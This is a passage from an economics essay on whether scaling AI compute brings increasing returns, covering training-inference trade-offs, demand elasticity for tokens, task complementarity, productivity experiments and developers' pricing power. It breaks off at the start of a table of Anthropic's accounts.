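Developers can combine techniques, though the savings don't usually add up in full. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies overtraining together with repeated sampling. For a fixed inference budget, a model a tenth of the size can make ten attempts at a question instead of one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 65 per cent for ten attempts at 10 per cent each. Applying this formula to a model's average success rate would overstate the benefit, because some questions are much harder than others, so the paper models the spread of difficulty.

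They fitted their scaling laws to 106 small models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text, than Chinchilla recommends. They then trained such models and confirmed that these did better at the same inference budget. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right also assumes someone can recognise the right answer.

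### What reasoning models add

Villalobos and Atkinson wrote before developers began training models to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) updates the estimate with data that include reasoning models. It groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best in each group used. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300.

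Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with the 2023 estimates. But those two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. The comparison also counts tokens rather than computation, and larger models use more computation per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, roughly as Chinchilla recommends, the model with ten times the training compute uses about 3.2 times as much computation per token. Inference compute then differs by a factor of about 4.5, which implies a c of about 0.65. Even that value may be too high if the models with more training compute also used newer methods.

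The rate also differs between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Across the wider data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, so extra inference compute could not always make up for a shortage of training compute.

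Toby Ord's estimates of c depend on the kind of training. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he cites earlier work suggesting that ten times the inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, which puts c between 1 and 2. For reinforcement learning, he estimated a much lower figure from OpenAI's o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, so c would be about 0.5. Epoch AI warns in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* against drawing strong conclusions from this, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute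 axes and the slopes depend on only a few points.

A value of 1 is therefore a convenient round number. Anything from 0.5 to 1.5 seems plausible, and values below 1 seem more likely for reasoning models if the correction for model size is about right.

### How far the trade-off stretches

Erdil and Besiroglu's derivation treats c as constant at every level of compute, but they acknowledge that even a combination of techniques usually works over only a few orders of magnitude. They reply that a developer who doubles both T and I keeps their ratio constant, so the trade-off only has to work within a limited range of ratios.

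Suppose c is 1 and the trade-off holds while T/I stays within a hundredfold range. A developer at the top of this range can cut training compute tenfold, raise inference compute tenfold and produce as much as before, which takes it to the bottom of the range. If it then runs a hundredth as many copies, its inference compute and output both fall a hundredfold. Its training and inference compute are now each a tenth of their original levels, and its output is a hundredth, as the formula predicts.

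That reply still doesn't allow increasing returns to continue forever, because everything a model produces requires some minimum amount of computation. Generating an original token, for example, takes at least about one FLOP. If output kept growing faster than the number of chips, a large enough stock of chips would produce tokens using less than that. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore limit the argument to training compute below some threshold, beyond which more training brings no meaningful improvement on the task. Increasing returns last only for "some number of doublings".

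The practical limit may be much closer. Villalobos and Atkinson think that combining techniques can save up to about two or three orders of magnitude of inference compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a rate at which it would grow by that much in three to five years. Returns on a product with a fixed standard of quality, such as routine translation, could therefore run out fairly soon unless developers find new ways to save inference compute. Returns would last longer if developers kept moving on to harder work, where they can still save a lot of it.

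Harder tasks also take more compute per copy. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that if a model needs more inference compute to perform well, its developer can run fewer copies at once. Doubling total inference compute would still double output, but from a lower starting level.

### Ordinary economies of scale

Many businesses' unit costs fall as they grow because they spread a fixed cost over more sales. A software company pays once to write a program and then very little to serve each additional customer. AI developers likewise benefit from spreading the cost of a training run over more users, but the effect weakens as they grow.

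A developer that spends $1 billion on training and $1 billion on inference can double its output by running twice as many copies of the same model, which raises its total cost from $2 billion to $3 billion. A second doubling raises the total to $5 billion, and a third raises it to $9 billion. Over these three doublings, the elasticity of output with respect to spending falls from 2 to about 1.1, because training becomes a small part of the total. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with c at 1, the developer also spends more on training as it grows. The elasticity then stays at 2, and the developer reaches eight times the output for about $5.7 billion.

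Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* proves that, given this trade-off, a developer minimises its total compute by putting a share of c/(1 + c) into training, which is half when c is 1. In that case, a developer using 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could move to 10 of each and serve its users equally well with about a fifth of the total compute.

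As a rough check, the same analysis uses Altman's statement that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training on 10 trillion tokens, at about three times the computation per token, takes nearly as much computation as generating those 36 trillion, as expected if c is near 1. The calculation ignores differences between OpenAI's models, and Altman's figure is now old.

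Longer reasoning weakens the usual economies of scale, because more of the cost comes with each answer and less of it is a fixed training cost that can be spread over many answers. Martens, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, argued in 2025 that fine-tuning and longer reasoning shift AI's costs away from expensive pretraining.

### When more output lowers the price

So far the price of output has been fixed, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume for simplicity. In practice, a developer usually has to charge less to sell much more. The effect on revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent.

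If e is constant, selling a quantity X requires a price proportional to X^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to X^(1−1/e). When training and inference compute both grow in proportion to total compute K, output X is proportional to K^(1+c). Combining the two gives

revenue ∝ K^((1+c)(1−1/e))

Revenue therefore grows superlinearly only if e is greater than (1 + c)/c. That threshold is 2 when c is 1, and 3 when c is 0.5. The condition comes from adding a textbook demand curve to Erdil and Besiroglu's model, and they did not publish it. It assumes that the demand curve doesn't shift.

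| Price elasticity e | Revenue exponent if c = 0.5 | Revenue exponent if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

When e is exactly 1, lower prices cancel out higher sales and revenue doesn't change at all. Below 1, producing more reduces revenue.

Published estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI tokens are well below the threshold. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, which lets researchers study the effect of price while holding the model's quality fixed. In the paper's two best-controlled estimates, a 1 per cent lower price went with 1.08 to 1.11 per cent more tokens. At an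 elasticity of 1.11 and a c of 1, doubling compute would raise revenue by only about 15 per cent.

The elasticity for the whole market is smaller still, because a customer who switches to a cheaper host adds to that host's sales but not to total sales. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response doesn't come from customers' choices. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise describes overall demand as inelastic, though some very cheap models attracted enough new use to raise total consumption.

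Estimates for cloud computing are similar. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013. It also cites two more recent studies, one with averages of 0.63 to 0.94 and the other with an average of about 0.5.

A single developer can face a much higher elasticity than the whole market does, because it can take customers from its rivals. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that for most of the period from 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI's Terra model cost 60 per cent less than before and its Luna model 90 per cent less. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, which implies elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. Use of OpenAI's Sol model, which launched on the same day as the other two but had no discount, rose only 1.1-fold, so general growth explains little of these increases.

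Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI said Sol made part of the cut possible by helping its engineers run the models more efficiently. This is another way a better model can save inference compute.

Terra's figure is close to the threshold of 2, but about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other developers. If those developers had cut their prices too, OpenAI would probably have gained much less. In that respect, the gain resembles the positional rewards that Fogelson and colleagues describe. The discount period was also short, and the baseline was the models' first two and a half weeks on the market, when use may not yet have settled.

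All these elasticities are short-run. Demirer and colleagues caution that firms take time to decide whether and how to use AI, so years of falling prices may raise use far more than a temporary discount does. In their data, the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they kept moving to better models, yet use grew enormously. The demand curve itself must therefore have shifted outward, as more firms adopted AI and better models became useful for more kinds of work.

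## How better models turn into more valuable work

How much a better model raises demand depends on what customers can do with it. Most jobs combine several tasks, and models are rarely equally good at all of them. Economists call tasks complementary when doing one well makes the others more valuable. When a job's tasks are complementary, a model that improves all of them at once can improve the whole job much more than any single task, but most of that gain can disappear if the model improves only some of them.

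### When qualities multiply

Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) gives its basic form, in which a firm's output is its workers' outputs multiplied together. The same formula works for tasks. If a product takes ten tasks and each preserves a share q of the product's maximum value, the finished product is worth q^10 times that value.

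Suppose a perfect product is worth $1 million and each of the ten tasks needed to make it has a quality of 0.9. The product is then worth about $349,000. Raising one task to 0.99 adds about $35,000. If the other nine tasks were already at 0.99, the same improvement would add about $82,000.

If a model did all ten tasks and its quality on each rose from 0.9 to 0.99, the product's value would rise to $904,000, so a 10 per cent increase in quality would multiply value by 2.6. More generally, if a model does n of the tasks, value grows as the nth power of its quality. In principle, this could produce an exponent as high as the 20 that Ord's figures require. But quality cannot exceed 1 here, so a model that starts at 0.9 on all ten tasks can raise value at most 2.9-fold. And if a model does only two of the ten tasks, the exponent is 2.

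In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that workers have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the next, so even when machines improve smoothly, a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none.

In a simple example, a worker has three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. A perfect day's work is worth $1,000. A worker who does all three tasks by hand spends a third of the day on each, so the work is worth about $37 (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × $1,000). A machine that does one task at a quality of 0.5 costs $100 a day.

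- With one machine, the worker gives half the day to each remaining task. Output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or $125, so the firm gains $88 and pays $100.
- With two machines, the worker gives the whole day to the last task. Output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or $250, so the firm gains $213 and pays $200.

At a machine quality of 0.48, neither option pays. Improving quality from 0.48 to 0.5 raises output nearly sevenfold and takes the machine's seller from no sales to $200 a day. The firm is only $13 better off, because it was close to indifferent before.

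The worker's remaining task also becomes more valuable. Improving its quality by 0.1 is worth $25 with two machines and $11 without them. For this reason, Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation, and they think indices that just add up the tasks exposed to AI overstate how many workers it will displace.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by looking at the order of tasks. Its model also builds on Kremer's, but the jumps come from AI doing consecutive steps, and these chains get longer as AI becomes more reliable. Two jobs where AI can do the same share of the tasks can therefore gain very different amounts, depending on whether those tasks are consecutive.

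### When the slowest task sets the pace

If a software team can write 10 features a week, review 12 and release 15, it ships 10. A model that doubles the speed of writing raises this to 12, and so does one that makes writing ten times faster, because the team can still review only 12. Growth economists call the slow tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

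Real bottlenecks are usually less strict, because extra code can make up for a little missing review. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, the slowest task sets a hard limit, as in the example. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats any economy with σ below 1 as a weak-link economy.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, work out how much of a gain survives when it has to pass through a human stage. If AI multiplies the work arriving at that stage by A, and human effort there stays the same, the output of the stage rises by a factor of

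[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is the percentage by which output at first rises when incoming work rises by 1 per cent. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Increase in incoming work | Output if σ = 0.25, θ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.25, θ = 0.9 | Output if σ = 1, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.21 times | 1.68 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times | 2.15 times | 3.16 times |
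| Unlimited | 1.26 times | 2.15 times | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, unlimited free code from AI would raise output by only 26 per cent. Doubling the amount of code achieves most of that gain. By the time the amount of code has grown tenfold, the elasticity of output with respect to code has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.001.

In the O-ring model, by contrast, a 10 per cent improvement in one task raises output by 10 per cent, however good that task already is. So whether complementarity helps the case for superlinear returns depends on how many tasks the AI model improves, and on whether a surplus in one can make up for a shortage in another. Jones thinks growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously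 each takes these bottlenecks.

AI developers recognise the problem too. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps when other factors limit progress. These factors include the speed of physical experiments, missing data, laws and habits. He expected intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, but not all. In the terms used here, he thinks σ is low in the short run and higher in the long run.

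### Reliability thresholds

Value can also jump within a single task. Suppose that leaving a model alone with a task saves $50 of labour, and that each mistake costs $5,000. If the model succeeds with probability p, the expected saving is

50 − 5,000 × (1 − p)

At 98 per cent reliability the firm loses $50 per task, at 99 per cent it breaks even, and at 99.9 per cent it saves $45. Progress up to 99 per cent therefore earns the firm nothing. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent earns it $45 of the $50 per task that perfect reliability would save.

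Supervision makes the jump smaller. If a person can check each result for $20 and correct mistakes cheaply, the firm saves close to $30 even with a much less reliable model. Using the model without checks saves more only if its reliability is above 99.6 per cent. The threshold therefore matters most where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

Total value would jump only if many tasks had thresholds close together. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) models this with tasks that range from simple to intricate, most of them in the middle. In the model, automation grows slowly until about 2030, speeds up through the mid-2030s as AI reaches the middle of the range, and levels off towards 2045. The automated share rises from about 10 to nearly 60 per cent. The acceleration follows from the assumed distribution of tasks, so the model illustrates the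 argument but isn't evidence for it.

Even a crowded middle would sustain fast returns only for a while. On the ECI slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, value has to double about every 4.5 points to keep pace with compute. The tasks that models newly master over each 4.5 points must therefore be worth as much as all the tasks they mastered before. If models could already do a tenth of some fixed list of tasks, measured by value, and value kept pace with compute, a tenfold increase in compute would let them do the whole list. After that, value could keep up only if people found new kinds of work for models to do, or if better work on the old tasks were worth much more.

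### Experiments that vary the model

Most studies of AI and productivity compare workers who have a model with workers who don't. To learn what better models are worth, researchers need to give different workers different models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) did this with 300 professional translators, who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator was randomly assigned one of 13 models or no model. The study covered 1,800 tasks of about ten minutes each. Three experienced translators graded every translation, and participants earned a bonus for high grades.

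When translators used models trained with ten times the compute, they took 12.3 per cent less time per task, received grades 0.18 standard deviations higher, and earned 16.1 per cent more per minute. Time per task fell by 21.1 per cent for translators who had been slower without AI, and by 4.9 per cent for those who had been faster.

Merali (2025) published a second experiment under the same main title. It covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again used 13 models. The tasks were longer, averaging about 26 minutes, and included revising a report, analysing a test and making slides. Workers earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 if an expert rated it at least 5 out of 7.

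The elasticity implied by such an effect is the logarithm of the change divided by the logarithm of 10. For the translators' earnings, that is ln 1.161 / ln 10, or about 0.065.

| Group and outcome | Effect of 10 times the training compute | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Translators, speed | 12.3% less time | 0.057 |
| Translators, earnings per minute | 16.1% higher | 0.065 |
| Other professionals, speed | 5.9% less time, not significant | 0.026 |
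| Other professionals, earnings per minute with bonuses | About 12% higher, not significant | 0.05 |

Merali reports that the professionals saved 6.3 per cent of their time, but the regression implies a saving of 5.9 per cent; 6.3 per cent is the corresponding increase in speed. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95 per cent range for the elasticity of about −0.02 to 0.08, which includes both zero and the translators' figure. Even the top of that range is far below 1.

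These elasticities somewhat understate how fast the value of the models grows, because they count output the worker could have produced alone. Translators took 601 seconds per task without AI and 414 with it, so the average model raised their output per hour by 45 per cent. Ten times the compute would raise that gain to about 66 per cent. The model's own contribution would therefore grow by nearly half, an elasticity of about 0.16. This contribution is closer to what a customer would pay for, but compute would still have to grow about 75-fold to double it.

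The second study's main result is that each year of progress in frontier models cuts task time by about 8 per cent, with 56 per cent of the gain coming from compute and 44 per cent from better algorithms. This split is shaky because Merali calculates it by subtracting the imprecise compute estimate from the yearly trend, and the two regressions cover different people. The yearly trend includes workers without any AI, whom Merali treats as if they had a model from November 2022, while the compute estimate covers only AI users. Part of the trend may therefore reflect the benefit of having any model at all.

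Merali also had experts grade the quality of the models' own answers to the self-contained analytical tasks. Ten times the compute raised these grades by 0.51 points out of 7, and the best models averaged more than 6, compared with 3.5 for people working alone. But the work of people who used the models averaged about 4.3 regardless of which model they used. People improved the answers of weak models but made those of the strongest models worse.

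The person seems to be the weak link within a single task here. Financial incentives don't explain this well, since handing in a strong model's answer unchanged would usually have earned the bonus. Perhaps participants couldn't tell that the answer was better than their own, or felt they ought to contribute something. Either way, firms could recover much of the lost quality without a new model by teaching people when to leave an answer alone.

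Both experiments used a fixed list of tasks, so they don't measure work that only a better model makes possible. They also gave people little time to learn or to reorganise their jobs. Participants in the second experiment could use only a text chatbot with few tools. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 a minute on tasks that involved several steps in other software. Current agents would probably do better on the multi-step tasks.

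### More code, fewer extra releases

Software developers use much more capable tools, and they leave detailed records of what they produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, when far fewer people had such tools.

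The study covers autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that edit code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone and submit a finished change. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three on each unit of work, ordered from smallest to largest. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project.

| Unit of work | Output after adoption |
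|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rise by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. This pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, the value used in the earlier table. The returns would look enormous if measured in lines of code but modest if measured in releases.

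More capable tools lead to more releases. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 per cent, a third of the effect of all the tools combined. But the share of the gain in commits that carries through to releases hasn't clearly improved. Measured in logarithms, it was about 31 per cent for autocomplete and about 25 per cent for all the tools together. Under the model, this share should be higher for tools that take over later stages, so agents may not yet have removed much of the human work that comes just before a release.

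Demirer, Musolff and Yang then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps released has increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not, and more of them fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or users may need time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out software that firms write for their own use, which could account for much of the value.

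*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. Staff had unlimited access to commercial coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times their earlier level. Some of that increase would have happened without AI. The study's preferred estimate, which compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same month, is that AI was raising output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Two stricter methods give average increases of only 14 to 18 per cent, which are weakly significant or not statistically significant,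 though He and colleagues argue that these averages understate an effect that grows with practice. They regard the company's gains as an upper bound, because few firms have such favourable conditions for AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so the extra pull requests were not just smaller pieces of the same work. Code review became the bottleneck. The load per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but can't rule out slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

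He and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from better models and how much from practice or heavier use, because developers were using AI more every month. Three new Claude models came out during the study, but when the researchers tested an invented release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

The company's bill for the coding tool Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. This implies an elasticity of output with respect to spending of about 0.18, a rough measure of the returns to heavier use. The true figure may be higher, because developers were also giving up another tool, Cursor, and the data exclude its cost.

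Returns that diminish this steeply can still be worth the money. If an engineer costs $12,000 a month, 46 per cent more output of the same value is worth about $5,500, far more than $856. But pull requests can't measure whether the extra output is as valuable. If the extra output shrank as much before reaching users as the gains on GitHub did, the margin would be much smaller.

### From assistance to full automation

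All these studies keep a person in the process, and that person's time limits the gain, so the elasticities they measure can't be extended to a model that works alone. If ten times the compute makes an assisted professional 5.9 per cent faster, it saves about 90 cents of labour on one of Merali's $15 tasks. If the same increase makes the model reliable enough to do the task alone, it saves the whole $15, which is about 17 times as much before subtracting the cost of running the model. Comparisons among assisted workers would not show that a model was close to that level of reliability.

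Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes the limiting case in which machines can do everything people can. Today, output is Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour, and labour is scarce. With M such machines, output becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M). Firms can build more machines, so labour is no longer a bottleneck. This result follows from assuming that machines, including robots for physical work, are perfect substitutes for people. It doesn't predict when such machines will exist.

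In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's model, an industry has to get very close to that limit before large gains are possible. With σ at 0.25, the maximum gain is 1.26-fold when people supply half of what a stage needs (θ of 0.5) and 10-fold when they supply a thousandth. A developer could therefore see poor returns for years and then much better ones, even if the scaling laws stay the same.

Merali's grades for unassisted models suggest that some short analytical tasks may already be close to this point, but an average of 6 out of 7 can hide rare, expensive mistakes. The software company offers more practical evidence. By April 2026, it attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI, and about a third of all pull requests had no human review. Its managers had begun to remove human review where it slowed work down, though people still chose what to build.

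## How much of the value becomes revenue and profit

The software company that doubled its pull requests paid $856 per developer each month for Claude Code and got extra output worth perhaps $5,500. On those figures, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, collected about 16 per cent of the value and its customer kept the rest. Revenue keeps pace with value only if that share holds steady as models improve. The share depends on how much better an AI company's model is than the customer's next-best option, and on how long that lead lasts.

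### Why a small lead can earn a large premium

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen published a model of why the best performers in some trades earn far more than people who are almost as good. In the model, this happens when buyers see several mediocre performances as a poor substitute for one excellent one, and the best performer can serve a large market at little extra cost, as a singer does by selling recordings.

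Suppose that a piece of work has quality q and price p, and that every purchase also takes up some of the buyer's own time, worth s. Buyers compare the full cost per unit of quality, (p + s)/q, and competition drives this to the same level v for all sellers. Rearranging gives the price:

p = vq − s

Suppose an answer from an AI model of quality 1.0 is worth $10 to a user, and an answer from a model of quality 1.1 is worth $11. If the user spends $9 worth of time writing each request and checking the answer, the provider can charge $1 per request for the first model and $2 for the second. The 10 per cent improvement doubles the price because the user spends the same amount of time with both models. If the better model also attracts twice as many requests, it earns four times the revenue.

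AI meets the second condition only in part, because every running copy of a model needs chips. In the public prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing, Anthropic described a market "where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). A developer without enough compute to meet demand leaves customers to its rivals even when its model is the best.

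Revenue is still very concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026), China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although the best Chinese models are only months behind. Quality can't explain the whole difference, since several of these firms let anyone download their models and run them without paying.

### What close rivals take away

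Rosen's formula gives the premium for a lead, but a lead can be very small. Suppose a rival sells its model at the cost of running it, and the leading model costs the same to run. A customer will pay the leader at most that cost plus the difference in value between the two models. Suppose also that value doubles every 4.5 ECI points, which would make it grow as fast as compute. The leader's largest possible markup then depends on its lead as follows.

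| Lead in ECI points | Value of the rival's model, relative to the leader's | Largest markup, as a share of the leader's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 54% | 46% |
| 8 | 29% | 71% |
| 16 | 9% | 91% |

The table doesn't include the level of quality. If the leader stays the same number of points ahead while all models improve, its share of the value stays constant. If rivals catch up, its revenue can fall even as models improve.

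The leading developers are close to the top row. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Leads are also short. In the scores published with Epoch AI's study of open models (2026), the lead passed from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro between August 2025 and April 2026. Going by release dates, the first six each led for between two and fifteen weeks, with a median of about five. Most of the new leaders scored less than three points above the model they replaced, well within the uncertainty of the scores, so customers may not have noticed some of the changes.

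Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the other limit on prices, because competition among hosts pushes the price of using them towards the cost of running them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. In cyber security, Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months. In the table, an 8-point lead allows a markup of 71 per cent of the value, so open models limit a leading developer's prices less than rivals with closed models of nearly equal quality do.

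But those rivals don't always compete for the same work. Fable 5.1 scores 3 points higher than Astra on Epoch AI's index of software engineering, while Astra has the record in mathematics. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied use on OpenRouter and found that many apps use several models at once. New models gained users quickly, and their use leveled off within weeks. Some took users mainly from competing models, while others brought in new users. Fradkin infers that models differ in kind as well as in quality, which gives developers some power over price even when a rival has a similar overall score.

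### What buyers pay for quality

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures the premium for quality directly, using 21,024 list prices and a capability score for each model, estimated from benchmark results much as the ECI is. A model one standard deviation more capable than another had a list price about 3.5 times as high in the thirteen months to February 2025, but only 1.9 times as high in the thirteen months to July 2026.

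The trend in the premium depends on which benchmarks go into the score, so the apparent decline may not show that competition is eroding it. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones show signs that developers may have trained on the questions. When Zhu left those six out, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the gaps between them did, and the premium rose from 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same period instead of falling. Both versions give roughly the same premium today and differ mainly in how large it was earlier.

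The models on sale became about one standard deviation more capable each year, while frontier models gained about 15 ECI points a year. If the two moved together, one standard deviation equals about 15 points, or a tenfold increase in compute on the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use. By this rough conversion, ten times the compute would raise the price per token by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, and developers would have to sell five or six times as many tokens for revenue to keep pace with compute. The premium for the best model may be higher than this market-wide average, and list prices leave out discounts, but higher prices alone still seem unlikely to pay for scaling.

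Developers can collect more by charging different customers different prices. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin analysed how a seller would do this when it can't observe how much each customer gains from an AI model. In their analysis, the seller offers several versions, each with a fixed fee and a charge for use, and lets customers choose among them. Heavier users pay a higher markup. Actual prices vary widely. Those in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) run from $0.01 per million input tokens for a small model from Liquid to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro.

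### How fast the price of a given capability falls

Every model's price premium shrinks with age, because customers can soon buy the same capability for less. Estimates of how fast this happens vary enormously, largely because researchers measure different prices.

One method is to track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that prices fell by factors ranging from 1.7 a year at the lowest level of performance to almost 32 a year at higher levels.

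Zhu instead estimated how the price of a given capability changed across the whole market. It fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with estimates ranging from 29 to 59 per cent depending on how the calculation treats errors in the capability scores and whether the scores include the six suspect benchmarks. Individual models' list prices fell by only 7 per cent a year. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model much. They release a better one at a similar price, so the price of capability falls in steps. Zhu found no decline in the first seven months of 2026.

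A task can become more expensive even as tokens get cheaper. If the price per token halves but a reasoning model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50 per cent more. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper, while the best results take more spending because reasoning models do better the more a user spends on running them. *The Price of Progress* attributes a significant part of the apparent progress on some benchmarks to more expensive models.

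The evidence on the cost of a completed task is thin. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023 for a user who always chooses the cheapest option. Zhu found no clear rise or fall, and withdrew a result on task prices from an earlier version of the paper. But Zhu's data are too limited to refute the thirteenfold estimate. They include only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in the summer of 2026, and cover 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options.

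Even the slow estimate implies a fast price decline for a business that has to recover a large investment. If the market price of a model's capability falls by 40 per cent a year, the seller can charge nearly a quarter less for it after six months. If the price falls thirteenfold a year, the seller can charge nearly three quarters less. A lower price doesn't necessarily reduce the margin, because the cost of serving a model falls too. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that it had made the cut "while preserving our margins".

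Users keep much of the value that developers cannot charge for. Economists call this consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service. They find that the surplus from generative AI exceeds its revenue.

### A developer's accounts

Until October 2026, outsiders knew about frontier developers' finances mainly from leaks. Anthropic's prospectus gives official figures. The table shows the company's operating accounts for the first half of 2026, in billions of dollars.

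| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
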